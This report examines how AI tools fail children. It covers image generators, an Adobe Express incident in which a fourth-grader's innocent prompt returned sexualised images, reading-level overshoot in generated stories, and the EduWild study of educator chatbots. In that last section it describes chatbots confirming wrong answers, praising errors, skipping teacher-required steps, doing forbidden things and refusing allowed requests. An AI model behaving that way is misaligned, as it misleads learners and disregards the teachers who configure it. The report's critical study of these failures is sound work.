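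Neither test settles whether naming an object makes a model draw it, because neither compares "a maze with no portals" with plain "a maze". Elfatairy and colleagues suggest such a comparison for future work. Still, when a prompt in the other test said there was no ambulance on the road, all three downloadable models drew one. Ambulances are rare on country roads, so the word itself is the most likely reason.

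The results show that the problem persisted through at least two generations of OpenAI's image generators after DALL-E 3. Today's commercial models may well do better. OpenAI scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 for removal on December 1, 2026, and neither test covers its successors.

Developers could have another AI model check each picture before a child sees it. Asking that model "Is there a portal?" is safer than asking "Is the maze free of portals?", because negation can make its judgments less reliable. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight AI judges, and all of them agreed less with humans when the question contained a negation, by up to 0.19 on the kappa scale.

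### Dragons in an art class

In the Chinese art course, many disappointing results came from requests the tool could not have fulfilled. Wang and colleagues studied one 40-minute lesson in which 24 pupils from grades 3 to 5 worked in three groups on models of dragons from a Chinese legend. Each group had a laptop with DALL-E 3 for pictures and GPT-4 Turbo for text, in separate chat windows. An adult sat with each group to help with typing, and in two groups the adults recalled being asked to type more than 90% of the time.

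The groups made 28 requests. The researchers judged from the pupils' reactions that the pupils found 9 of the answers and pictures wrong and 11 correct but unhelpful, which leaves 8 that helped. One group asked DALL-E for instructions on making a dragon's back out of craft materials and got a picture. Another asked GPT for a picture of a finished model, which it could not draw.

Wang and colleagues then renamed the two windows "Think Tank" and "Little Painter" and added a short introduction to each. In later lessons, they recorded no answers that pupils took to be wrong. The new names probably helped, but the assignment had also changed from models to posters, and some of the pupils were older or had used the tools before.

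Counts based on pupils' reactions also miss errors the pupils couldn't recognise. One group got the idea of giving its dragon blue eyes from a DALL-E picture, and the paper doesn't say whether the dragon in the legend has blue eyes.

Speech input was meant to spare pupils the typing, but their spoken requests were often incomplete. A group making a poster for pupils about to sit an exam asked for "blessings related to dragons" without mentioning the exam. The answer fit the request as worded, with blessings for New Year, birthdays and weddings.

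Some pupils became good at asking for what was missing. One group wanted a picture of a Zhuang Yuan, the top scholar in China's old imperial examinations. They asked for one in a red robe, then a cartoon version, then a young one. Each time, they asked for something the picture should show, so they could see at a glance whether it was there.

### Rewording the maze

The same approach works for G.'s maze. The first two prompts below are G.'s, and the others are illustrations.

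| Prompt | What a child can check |
|---|---|
| A simple maze | Very little, since almost any maze is simple in some way |
| A simple maze, no portals, for kids | Whether there is a portal, but not whether it is "for kids" |
| A maze seen from above, with black walls and plain white paths | The viewpoint, the colours, and whether the paths are empty |
| The same, with one opening on the left edge and one on the right | The number of openings and where they are |
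| The same, with three dead ends | Whether the maze is as simple as the child wanted |

The third prompt excludes portals without naming them, along with treasure chests, monsters and anything else a rewriting step might put on the paths. The last prompt replaces "simple" with a number, so a child and a teacher can agree on whether the picture meets it.

A more detailed request can also fail in more ways. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, the best model met a single positive requirement 76.3% of the time, but met two together only 50.1%. Positions and numbers are especially risky. Betker and colleagues found DALL-E 3 unreliable at placing objects, because the model that wrote its training captions was unreliable at describing where things were. It makes sense to add one requirement at a time and stop once the maze is good enough.

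An image generator can draw a convincing maze that has no way through, so the child should trace the route with a finger before building a game on it. The paths also have to be wide enough for the character, and the easiest test is to drag the character onto the picture. If the only problem is a portal, painting over it in the drawing editor may be quicker than writing another prompt.

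## A school book cover that came back sexualised

An image generator can also return pictures unsuitable for children. In December 2025, a fourth-grade class at Delevan Drive Elementary School in Los Angeles had to write a book report on *Pippi Longstocking*, the Swedish children's classic about a girl with red plaits, and then either draw a cover for it or make one with AI. CalMatters' February 2026 news report *AI images scandalized a California elementary school* gives the fullest account of what followed.

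One girl used Adobe Express for Education, design software her teacher had provided. She typed "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out", a fair description of Pippi, but the software returned sexualised pictures of women in lingerie and bikinis. Her father, Jody Hughes, contacted other parents, who said they got similar results on their children's school-issued Chromebooks.

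*California Kids Served X-Rated Images From Supposedly Safe AI Tool*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, describes four pictures. Three showed a woman in a tight short skirt and long black stockings, and the fourth showed a woman in what appeared to be lingerie. The article mentions no bikinis, so the two outlets may have been describing different sets of pictures, perhaps including some that parents made. "X-rated" overstates what the article describes, but the pictures were plainly wrong for a nine-year-old's homework.

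Days later, the parent group Schools Beyond Screens told the Los Angeles school board that it opposed any further use of the Adobe software. A district spokesperson told CalMatters that the pictures did not meet district standards and that "we are collaborating with Adobe to address the issue". Charlie Miller, Adobe's vice president of education, said the company had rolled out changes within 24 hours of hearing about the incident.

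### How harmless words could lead there

CalMatters' report includes no technical explanation from Adobe, so the causes suggested here are inferences from how image generators work.

The prompt names neither Pippi nor the book. The girl seems to have turned the character's surname into a description, which put "long stockings" at the front of the prompt. Image generators tend to produce pictures like those with similar captions, and nothing in these eleven words indicates a cartoon or a children's book. Even "girl" is weak evidence of a child, because people often use it for grown women.

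The training pictures may have made this worse. On its help page for school administrators, Adobe says it trained Firefly, the models behind the software's image features, partly on Adobe Stock, a library of pictures for sale. Stock libraries serve advertisers, so their photographs of long stockings probably show adult fashion models far more often than storybook characters.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could outweigh the rest of the prompt. Suppose a library has 900 fashion photographs of long stockings and 100 pictures of children's characters wearing them. Red hair and braids appear in 1% of the fashion photographs and 5% of the children's pictures. Although these details are five times as common in the children's pictures, nine fashion photographs match the whole description and only five children's pictures do. A common association can also outweigh a rarer, better-fitting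 one in a model, even though the model doesn't look up and count pictures.

Naming Pippi might not have helped much. The only training material Adobe's help page lists is Adobe Stock, openly licensed pictures and pictures whose copyright has expired. Pippi is still in copyright, so Firefly may have had few pictures of her to learn from.

Amy Eguchi, who teaches computer science education at the University of California, San Diego, also suspected that the prompt's wording was at fault. She told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it probably hadn't mentioned a picture book for fourth graders. A Los Angeles parent identified only as Julie objected that this blamed a nine-year-old who had typed something innocent.

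Eguchi is probably right that more context would have changed the pictures, but Julie has the better argument about responsibility. Adobe knew that this version of its software was for schools, and could have automatically added "suitable for young children" to every request. The California Department of Education's *Guidance for the Safe and Effective Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published a few weeks after the incident, places prompt design in grades 9 and 10, but the girl was in grade 4. Eguchi herself advises against letting elementary pupils use AI tools without an adult.

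The content filter was the last safeguard. Every word in the prompt was harmless, so there was no reason for a prompt filter to block it, but an image filter should have caught the results. Perhaps it missed them because it checked mainly for nudity, or because it applied a standard meant for adult customers, for whom a woman in a short skirt or a bikini is ordinary advertising material.

### What Adobe had told schools

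Adobe (2024) announced new features for the education version in August 2024 and described its AI as "designed to be safe for the classroom". It suggested that pupils make book report posters from a text prompt, which is very close to the Delevan assignment. On an undated page for schools, Adobe also invites users to try "describing people, places and things", as the girl did when she described a person.

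Some of Adobe's other assurances, including those on its 2025 back-to-school page, had little to do with whether a generated picture would suit a child.

| What Adobe had told schools | How it applied to the book cover |
|---|---|
| Filters cover both prompts and results | The prompt was harmless, and the filter on results let the pictures through |
| Firefly's training pictures are licensed or out of copyright | This reduces copyright risk, but a licensed picture can still be unsuitable for a child |
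| Safe Search is on by default for schools | This applies to searching for existing pictures, not to generating new ones |
| Administrators can switch generative AI off | It was on by default for all pupils and teachers |
| A curriculum teaches responsible use of AI | It was for middle school and above |

According to the administrators' page, which Adobe updated in October 2025, a school also could not turn off image generation and keep the other Firefly image features. It could set up separate profiles for different groups and turn off all of these features for younger pupils only. But schools that imported their class lists automatically through Clever or ClassLink had a single profile for everyone on those lists. It isn't clear which arrangement Los Angeles had.

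Merod (2026) reports in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* that Los Angeles pupils could use approved generative AI only if they were at least 13, had completed lessons in digital citizenship and had reviewed the district's policy on responsible use. Fourth graders are usually nine or ten. Julie told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the policy existed but that she didn't know who enforced it. If the rule covered Adobe Express, as it appears to have, the assignment should not have offered AI at all. Blocking AI for pupils under 13 would have prevented the incident, however well the filter worked.

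### A fault that a child found

The girl was doing homework when this happened, and her father found out and acted. The Common Sense Media survey found that children often don't tell an adult, so schools can't count on a parent finding out. Other pupils may have got similar pictures from Adobe Express and closed the window without telling anyone.

The parents' repeat attempts make it unlikely that the girl had typed something else or that her pictures were a rare result. But they don't show how often the failure occurred, because the published accounts don't include the number of attempts, and parents who got a harmless cartoon had less reason to report it.

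CalMatters asked Miller how Adobe had vetted the tool before releasing it, but he did not answer. Adobe may have tested thousands of prompts and missed this one, especially if its testers concentrated on words that sound suggestive. Without an answer, schools can't tell whether the testing was poor or the failure was unusually hard to find.

CalMatters describes the software's AI as recently added. But Adobe's announcement had listed the "Generate Image" feature 16 months before the incident, so it may have been new only to the district. Adobe could also have changed the model in the meantime, which would have made earlier tests out of date.

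Teachers know better than most what pupils are likely to type, but they may be reluctant to test a tool. *Inappropriate Adobe Express AI Image Output* (2026), a blog post about education technology in Wales, recounts a conversation with a primary school's digital lead. He worried about what innocent prompts might produce in Adobe Express, but was afraid to test it properly in case his account was flagged or locked. He also complained that schools had no guidance on the right age for the tool, or on what to do if it produced something inappropriate. A supplier could solve part of this problem by giving schools test accounts and telling staff that they won't be penalised for looking for faults.

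### What a fix in 24 hours can show

Adobe's fast response suggests that the company took the complaint seriously and could change the product quickly. CalMatters does not report what Adobe changed. Retraining an image generator normally takes much longer than a day, so Adobe more likely blocked some words, tightened a filter or added instructions to children's prompts.

Blocking the phrase "long stockings" would stop the reported prompt, but might not protect a child who wrote "stripy socks". It could also block a request for Christmas stockings. A stricter image filter would cover more prompts, but might reject pictures of swimmers and ballet dancers. Extra instructions could steer the model towards cartoons, though image generators often ignore part of a prompt.

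Repeating the original prompt after the fix is a sensible first check, but a few clean results prove little. If a fraction *p* of pictures is still unsuitable, and each picture is independent of the others, then:

chance of seeing no unsuitable picture in *n* tries = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose 3% of the pictures are still unsuitable. A tester who makes 20 pictures would have a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who makes 100 would have about a 5% chance. Yet a class of 30 children making four pictures each would get, between them, an average of three to four unsuitable ones.

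That calculation covers a single prompt, and children describe the same character in many ways. A convincing check would use a wide range of children's own wording, and someone would have to repeat it whenever Adobe changed the model or the filter. The fix may have worked for prompts other than the one in the news, but a parent or teacher could not tell from the 24-hour figure.

### Would California's guidance have helped?

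The state superintendent of schools, Tony Thurmond, sent revised guidance to school districts on January 9 (*Release of California Artificial Intelligence in Education Guidance*, 2026). Districts do not have to follow it. The education department had been working on the guidance for several months, under laws passed in 2024, although the timing makes it look like a response to the incident.

Much of the document concerns what pupils should learn about AI and how they might misuse it. Its list of unacceptable uses includes cheating in exams and making offensive images of classmates, neither of which resembles what the girl did. It also offers pupils a rubric for judging AI outputs by accuracy, relevance, clarity and fairness, but not by suitability for their age. Under relevance, it suggests that pupils consider whether they need to reword the prompt. That is reasonable advice when an answer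 is dull, but poor advice for a pupil who has been shown a picture of a woman in lingerie.

The most useful part of the guidance for this case is a checklist for districts choosing a tool, with questions about the risk of inappropriate content and safeguards such as content filtering. Katherine Goyette, the department's computer science coordinator until January, defended the guidance to CalMatters by pointing to its calls for administrators to consider potential harms before use and to involve families in evaluating tools. Julie Flapan, director of the Computer Science Equity Project at UCLA, agreed with the advice to vet tools but said the guidance did not explain how.

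Flapan's criticism fits the facts well. A district that used the checklist in 2025 could have found Adobe's statement that it filtered prompts and results, ticked the box and gone ahead. Someone has to try the filter to find out whether it works on what a fourth grader types. The checklist also recommends planning how to monitor a pilot, and a pilot might have caught the problem. But if adults don't test the tool before pupils join the pilot, a child is still the first to see the picture.

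Other critics wanted firmer limits. Hughes thought that schools should not tell pupils to use image generators for homework, and that elementary pupils were too young for them. Charles Logan, a former teacher who works on responsible technology at Northwestern University, objected that the guidance gave parents and teachers no clear way to opt out. The checklist includes a question for districts about accommodations for pupils who "cannot or should not use AI tools", but it does not give families a right to them. Mark Johnson of Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, praised the guidance. He also wanted more support for teachers, and a graduation requirement in AI and computer science.

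On June 25, the department followed up with a template that districts can adapt, according to Thurmond's *Release of Model Policy* (2026). The California Department of Education's *Model Policy* has 26 principles and is also voluntary. It recommends evaluating every AI tool before use for educational value, ethical implications, data privacy, potential bias and equitable outcomes. A careful evaluator might look for sexualised pictures under ethics or bias, but the policy doesn't list age-unsuitable output among the things to check, and it sets no minimum age.

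Another principle is to train all staff to check AI-generated content before giving it to pupils. That wouldn't have helped at Delevan, where the picture went straight from the software to the child.

The template does assign responsibility when a tool makes something inappropriate, an issue the Welsh digital lead raised. A district that adopts it accepts accountability for AI outputs. However, its recommended contract terms for suppliers cover data privacy and security, not what the tool may show a child. Unless its lawyers added such a term, a district could take responsibility for a picture and have no contractual claim against the company whose software made it.

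More recommendations may follow. *CA SB1288*, the 2024 California law behind the guidance and the template, requires the state's working group on AI in education to report to legislators by January 1, 2027, and then dissolve.

### Los Angeles switches AI off

The district went much further than the state. On September 2, 2026, it announced that software now blocked all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets. The announcement surprised parents and even the school board, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). The block covers the 2026–27 school year, while the district reviews how schools use AI and what safeguards they need. A new committee on generative AI first met on the day of the announcement.

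The Los Angeles block is hard to attribute to one book cover nine months earlier, because New York City announced its own one-year ban for elementary and middle schools on the same day. The block also reaches well beyond the Delevan case. The existing age rule already excluded fourth graders, so the main change for them is that software now enforces it. Older pupils have lost tools they were previously allowed to use.

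That loss is the main argument against a general ban. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology had many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions among education experts and students.

The block is also hard to make complete, because other software increasingly has AI built in. AI-written summaries can appear when pupils search the web on school Chromebooks. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the summaries, but Education Week (2026) points out that pupils can't easily "unsee" an answer. A rule to ignore unsuitable pictures would have the same problem, because it applies only after a child has seen one.

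In November, Google announced that schools would have to opt in to AI if they wanted to keep using its search engine. Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement, Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*

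## Stories and explanations that overshoot the reading level requested

Most adults can see at a glance that a picture is wrong for a nine-year-old. It is harder to tell whether a model has obeyed a constraint such as "write this for a seven-year-old", so researchers usually start with a readability formula. One of the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, dates from 1975, when its developers wanted to rate reading material for US Navy personnel. It turns two averages into an American school grade:

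grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A seven-year-old is usually in grade 1 or 2. Here is the calculation for two passages of 100 words:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 5 | 12 |
| Syllables | 150 | 120 |
| 0.39 × words per sentence | 7.8 | 3.25 |
| 11.8 × syllables per word | 17.7 | 14.16 |
| Grade, after subtracting 15.59 | 9.9 | 1.8 |

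By this measure, passage B suits a seven-year-old and passage A suits a teenager. More than half of the difference comes from sentence length. If a writer split passage A into 12 sentences and kept every word, its score would fall from 9.9 to 5.4.

### What the score leaves out

Syllable counts are a poor guide to whether a child knows a word. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (Shen, Gilda and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a kindergarten story from a phonics course, which teaches children to match letters with sounds. One sentence reads, "The yak digs to get a yam from the plant." Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.1, although many five-year-olds have never heard of a yak or a yam. Three-syllable words such as "banana" and "elephant" raise the score, even though most five-year-olds know them.

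The formula also doesn't measure how difficult the ideas are. In *Classroom AI*, Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026) asked adults to rate explanations that a model had written for different grades. One rater gave the lowest mark to an explanation of a computer networking topic for the youngest pupils. The rater wrote that the wording was clear but that children that age would struggle with the concept itself.

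Shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the score unchanged, so a text doesn't have to make sense to score well. The length of the text doesn't affect the score either, so the six-paragraph answer that one fifth-grader found hard to follow would score the same as a single paragraph in the same style.

In *CLARA* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), early-years educators compared 60 pairs of published children's stories and judged which story in each pair was more demanding. The Flesch-Kincaid readability formula matched their judgements 58% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-4o matched them 67% of the time when asked directly. The best method matched them 81% of the time. It used GPT-4o to pick from a list of 122 the skills that a story required, such as following cause and effect or seeing another person's point of view, and then added up the ages linked to those skills.

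The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the formula because most of the stories were for children aged 2 to 8, many of whom would hear them read aloud, and the English texts were translations from Chinese. Still, a high score is fairly good evidence that a text is too hard for a beginner, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it is suitable.

### Stories for preschoolers and beginning readers

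*On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (Valentini, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Vicuna, three models that are now long out of date. Each model wrote 250 stories from prompts that asked for a story for a preschooler, for a child of three, four or five, or simply for a "children's story". The researchers then looked up the words in a database of the average age at which people learn them.

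None of the 750 stories kept entirely to words that children learn by the age of six. But every prompt also required five words that children typically learn between six and nine, such as "chandelier" and "stethoscope", and the paper doesn't say that the count excluded them. If it included them, any story that followed the prompt would have failed. Only 49 of 1,026 professional picture books stayed within the limit either, and the average word in ChatGPT's stories was barely harder than the average word in the books.

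The readability scores are stronger evidence of a problem. The generated stories averaged grade 6.4 on Flesch-Kincaid, against 2.9 for the picture books. The five required words can't easily explain the whole gap. If each appeared twice in a 200-word story and had two more syllables than an ordinary word, the 20 extra syllables would raise the score by 1.2 grades, about a third of the gap. Naming a particular age in the prompt made little difference.

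Shen and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 129 phonics lessons for kindergarten to grade 2. Each model wrote ten stories per lesson. The researchers scored them with the Spache formula, which suits the early grades better because it uses a list of familiar words in place of syllables:

grade = 0.141 × (words per sentence) + 0.086 × (% of unfamiliar words) + 0.839

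GPT-4o's stories had an average reading level of 3.31, too hard for most of the intended readers. Llama's averaged 2.54, which is about right for grade 2 but too hard for kindergarten. Llama worked from a small set of keywords and repeatedly used Sam, Pam, pigs and mats, which may partly explain its lower average.

The researchers then trained three much smaller models on these stories, and the best had an average Spache score of 2.34. Its training gave more weight to stories that did well on five automatic measures, including Spache, so a better Spache score was expected. The small models could also produce difficult or nonsensical text. One story opens with a 33-word sentence about the "bustling town of Eldoria", describes a girl with "insatiable curiosity", and ends with "Fern towered whirlwind unbreakable."

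The study couldn't establish whether the stories used the letter sounds that each lesson specified, which was the most important constraint, because neither of the two automatic checkers the researchers tried could handle the course's notation. A sentence full of spellings that a beginning reader hasn't been taught may be harder for that child than its score suggests.

### Explanations for a chosen grade

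Explanations are harder to simplify than stories because the writer can't change the subject. Oh and colleagues first looked at how unmodified models answer questions, apparently without requesting a particular grade level. They combined seven readability formulas to place each answer in one of six bands. When GPT-4o answered questions that people had typed into Google, 0.07% of its answers fell in the band for grades 1 and 2, and half were at high school or college level.

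The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B each question in 54 versions, combining six audiences with nine limits on sentence length. Asking for a grade level helped, but no single prompt consistently produced the intended level. Although a sixth of the prompts asked for an answer for first-graders, only 5.6% of the 1.29 million answers were in the lowest reading-level band.

The researchers sorted all the answers, including those that missed the requested level, by the level they had actually reached. They then trained six copies of GPT-4o-mini, one on each band. On average, these models hit the intended band 35.6 percentage points more often than prompting did, with little loss of accuracy on science questions. The researchers used the same formulas to sort the training data and score the results, but adults who ranked the answers by difficulty mostly agreed with the intended order.

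Newer models can undershoot the requested reading level as well as overshoot it. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash for passages at five levels, from grades 6–8 up to grades 14–20. All three models have newer successors. With a single prompt, the tested models hit the requested band only 21% to 32% of the time. Passages for the two easiest bands were roughly two to three grades too easy, while those for grades 10–12 and above were 5.5 to 11.6 grades too hard.

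*RephQA* (2025), a test of public-health answers, also found models writing more simply than requested. Models asked for grades 6, 9, 12 and 15 wrote harder answers for higher grades but missed the grades themselves. So the evidence for overshooting is strongest for the youngest readers, and it comes mainly from older models. A model that writes at grade 4 or 5 when asked for grade 7 can write simply, but Zhou and colleagues requested nothing below grade 6, so their results don't show whether it could write for a seven-year-old.

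### Why the level drifts

Models learn mostly from text that adults wrote for other adults. *EduAdapt* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) used a language model to sort about 122,000 Wikipedia passages on science and related subjects by grade. The model classified about 14% as suitable for grades 1 to 5 and 70% only for grades 9 to 12. Wikipedia is only one source of training text, but Oh and colleagues cite a similar slant towards college level in two collections of sample answers that developers have used to train chatbots.

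Topic words also raise the score. If "photosynthesis" replaced five one-syllable words in passage B, the score would rise from 1.8 to 4.2. A model can't explain photosynthesis for long without the word, and a pupil who has just learned it in class may not find it hard. In such cases, a text may miss its target because the formula overestimates its difficulty.

The level can also change from one reply to the next in a long conversation. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) set up four small open models as Spanish tutors for beginner, intermediate or advanced learners, with the same model also playing the pupil. Over nine turns, the tutors' Spanish generally got harder, and the differences between the three levels shrank.

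One likely reason is that the system prompt, which specified the level, made up less and less of the text the model was continuing. The simulated pupil may also have contributed, since its prompt didn't tell it to write like a beginner. A real child's three-word messages might lead the tutor to write more simply.

*Drift No More?* (2025), which studied long conversations more generally, found that drift from the original goal levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. A developer could try repeating the reading level alongside each of the child's messages.

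### Better prompts, rewriting and restricted vocabulary

A more detailed prompt is the easiest remedy, but seems to help only a little. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, compared four ways of keeping a Japanese conversation partner at a learner's level. These are the results for the model Qwen 2.5 in simulated conversations, with length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model handles:

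| Method | Words above the learner's level | Average reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 15.7% | 104 tokens |
| Prompt with a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 known expressions | 14.4% | 128 tokens |
| Five drafts, of which software picks the easiest | 14.7% | 107 tokens |
| Steering the choice of words | 13.3% | 76 tokens |

As a language model writes, it scores every possible next token. Steering combines that score with one from a small classifier that estimates whether the sentence will end up at the right reading level. Hard words become less likely but remain possible. The developer needs access to the model's scores, so Jin and colleagues could steer Qwen but not GPT-4.

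Six university students who tried the systems could understand 39.4% of replies with the plain prompt and 83.3% with steering, although the change in vocabulary was small. Shorter replies may explain some of the gain, because they give a learner fewer chances to meet an unknown word. *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (Glandorf, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a similar technique to add grammar that learners should practise, and got 59.3% of the requested forms into the replies.

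*SRS-Stories* (Kamzela, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compared two ways of writing stories for learners of English that kept to a word list while introducing ten new words. One method blocked unknown words during writing and forced the new ones in. It did less well than the other, which let Llama 3.1 70B write freely, used ordinary software to find the words that weren't on the list, and asked the model to replace them, up to five times.

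Blocking left 6.71% of words unknown, or about 36 in a typical story, while checking and rewriting left 0.64%, or about four. Human raters also found the rewritten stories more grammatical, though no more coherent or interesting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking, because forcing in ten unrelated words could easily have damaged the grammar by itself.

Zhou and colleagues used the same idea to control reading level. Their software averages the scores from four readability formulas, prompts the model to change words or sentences, and rejects any edit that drops too many names, numbers or keywords. This brought 92.5% to 98.8% of passages into the target band, usually within two rounds. But the software edits each passage until its score is right, so a high success rate mostly confirms that it works as designed. It would also accept a passage in which "increased by 20 percent"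 had become "decreased by 20 percent", because the number is still there.

Some difficult words are hard to replace with simpler ones. Valentini and colleagues asked people to find simpler synonyms for 750 difficult words in the generated stories, and only 315 replacements passed a check that they were easier and kept the meaning. Simplifying a question can also remove its scientific content. Naeem and colleagues examined weak questions that a model had written for younger pupils and found that many were clearly worded but had shifted from science to everyday details.

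For a tool used by seven-year-olds, checking and rewriting is probably the most practical choice, because it works with any model and produces a list of words that still need attention. A teacher can then decide whether a word like "photosynthesis" should stay.

### What hard text does to a young reader

Valentini and colleagues, citing a 2013 paper by Jessica Horst, report that children focus on and remember a target word better when fewer other unfamiliar words surround it. This is a good reason to limit the hard words in a story meant to teach vocabulary, but the story can still include some. Nearly all the picture books in their collection did, and an adult reading aloud can explain them.

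Text can also be too easy. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compares how LLMs and German children describe picture stories, and warns that AI text could pull children towards a poorer vocabulary. It bases this warning on differences between the texts and didn't measure any effect on children.

None of the experiments described here had children read what the models wrote. Formulas, other models, educators and adult readers were used to assess it. The results therefore don't show whether a story two grades too hard makes a seven-year-old give up, guess or ask for help, or whether lowering its reading-level score would improve understanding. Researchers could test the effect on understanding by giving children either the original or the simplified version of a story and asking them to retell it.

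## Chatbots that skip the teacher's instructions

Besides setting a reading level, a teacher might tell a chatbot to find out what a pupil already knows, ask one question at a time or finish with a summary. Liu and colleagues could check whether chatbots followed such requests because their collection, *EduWild*, pairs each conversation with the teacher's written instructions.

All the users were adults, and the chatbots served higher education. Between February 2025 and July 2026, 85 college educators built 217 chatbots during an online AI training programme. They used Playlab, a nonprofit website where a teacher writes a system prompt in ordinary language and shares the chatbot through a link. Only 35 of the chatbots reached their intended users, and the analysis covers those users' 900 conversations. Most of the 35 ran on versions of Anthropic's Claude that newer models have since surpassed.

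The same kinds of failure probably occur in schools, because school products run on similar models and a schoolteacher writing a first system prompt has much the same task as a college teacher. The system prompts of the 35 chatbots had a median length of 500 words, and a model could skip a step in a prompt that long whatever the user's age.

The percentages for adults don't apply to children. Many of the adults asked about a syllabus or a due date, which young children rarely do. The same replies would also probably overload children more often, since a reply that an adult can manage may be far too much for a nine-year-old. But whatever the user's age, only someone who has read the teacher's instructions can tell that a chatbot has skipped a step.

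### Twenty-nine kinds of failure

Liu and colleagues sorted failures into 29 codes in four groups. The examples here come from their codebook, which uses them as illustrations.

| Group | Codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 7 | A student asks for the derivative of x³, which is 3x². The chatbot answers 3x, and confirms it when the student repeats it. |
| Workflow | 9 | The chatbot asks four questions in one message. The student replies "yes", and the rest go unanswered. |
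| Diagnostic | 6 | A student writes 7 × 8 = 54, and the chatbot replies "Exactly right, well done." |
| Pedagogical | 7 | A student pastes in a problem, and the chatbot's first reply is the complete solution. |

A chatbot ignores a constraint when it skips a required step or does something the teacher prohibited. It gives misleading guidance when it states a wrong fact or misses a mistake. Overload counts as an ignored constraint only if the teacher had limited the length or the number of questions.

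Most of the codes came from earlier research on tutoring. After reading the conversations, the researchers added two more, one for skipped steps and one for replies in the wrong language or format. Skipped steps were the most common failure, so the study could have missed its main result if it had used only the existing codes.

Several codes describe opposite failures. One covers chatbots that give the full solution too early, and another covers chatbots that keep hinting at a definition the student only needs to look up. A chatbot can also do something the teacher forbade, or refuse a request the teacher allowed. A developer who tries hard to prevent one of these failures may cause more of its opposite.

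### Training a judge to apply the codes

Two human annotators separately labelled 45 conversations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. They then discussed their disagreements, settled on final labels and revised the codebook. The researchers gave the LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the revised codebook and ten other labelled conversations as examples. Agreement between the judge's labels and the final human labels on the same 45 conversations had a kappa of 0.85.

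The model agreed with the final human labels better than the humans had agreed with each other, partly because those labels no longer contained each person's individual mistakes. The comparison also favored the model because the researchers had revised the codebook after discussing the same 45 conversations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a test on a separate sample would be stronger evidence.

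The human kappa also pools all 29 codes, which can hide weak agreement on some of them. Suppose there were only two codes, one present in 90% of conversations and the other in 10%, and two people assigned each code at random at those rates. They would agree 82% of the time. Half of the pooled labels would be positive, so chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64, even though kappa for each code separately would be zero. The effect in *EduWild* would be much smaller because its codes differ less in frequency, but agreement on the subtler codes could still be well below the pooled kappa.

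A judge most needs checking on those subtler codes. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) cites a warning from earlier research that language models can be unreliable at labelling nuanced features of educational conversations, and that each new task needs its own test. It is fairly easy to decide whether a reply contains a complete solution, but harder to decide whether it is too much for a particular learner, because that depends on what the learner can handle.

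Some researchers run the judge more than once. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to assess conversations between a tutor and 359 Dutch high-school pupils on 14 yes-or-no features. Running it three times and taking the majority answer raised its consistency with itself to 94.31%. This reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge repeats.

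Chang and colleagues also compared the scores with what pupils did. Conversations that led to a practice exercise averaged 0.599, against 0.560 for the others. The gap is small, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, so it usefully supplements a comparison with human labels.

### Accurate answers with steps missing

These were the main results for the 900 conversations:

| Failure | Conversations | Share |
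|---|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 484 | 53.8% |
| Overloaded the user with information or questions | 334 | 37.1% |
| Did not explain its role and scope at the start | 301 | 33.4% |
| Did something the teacher had forbidden | 149 | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 91 | 10.1% |

Checking replies for factual errors would have missed most of these failures. Such a check covers only what a reply says, so it doesn't catch a skipped step. Even if all 91 conversations with incorrect content had also skipped a step, the other 393 of the 484 conversations with a skipped step (81%) would have had no factual errors. By the same calculation, at least 73% of the conversations with overload had none.

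Models probably skip steps because nothing tracks which ones they have completed. The most plausible reply to a student's question is usually an answer. Even if the system prompt tells the model to check what the student already knows, the conversation can run smoothly to the end without that check.

Some of the 484 may not be entirely the chatbots' fault. In 28% of the conversations, the user left after one exchange, so the chatbot had no chance to give a closing summary if the teacher had asked for one. The codes for skipped steps and missing introductions also occurred together in 232 conversations. Where the teacher had required an introduction, a single omission could count as both.

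The five busiest chatbots account for 56.4% of the conversations, so they also strongly affect the overall results. The 53.8% figure describes this collection well, but another group of teachers could easily get a different one.

Overload took two forms: too much information (27.1%) and several questions at once (21.1%). Only 100 conversations had both, so shortening replies wouldn't be enough if chatbots still asked several questions at once.

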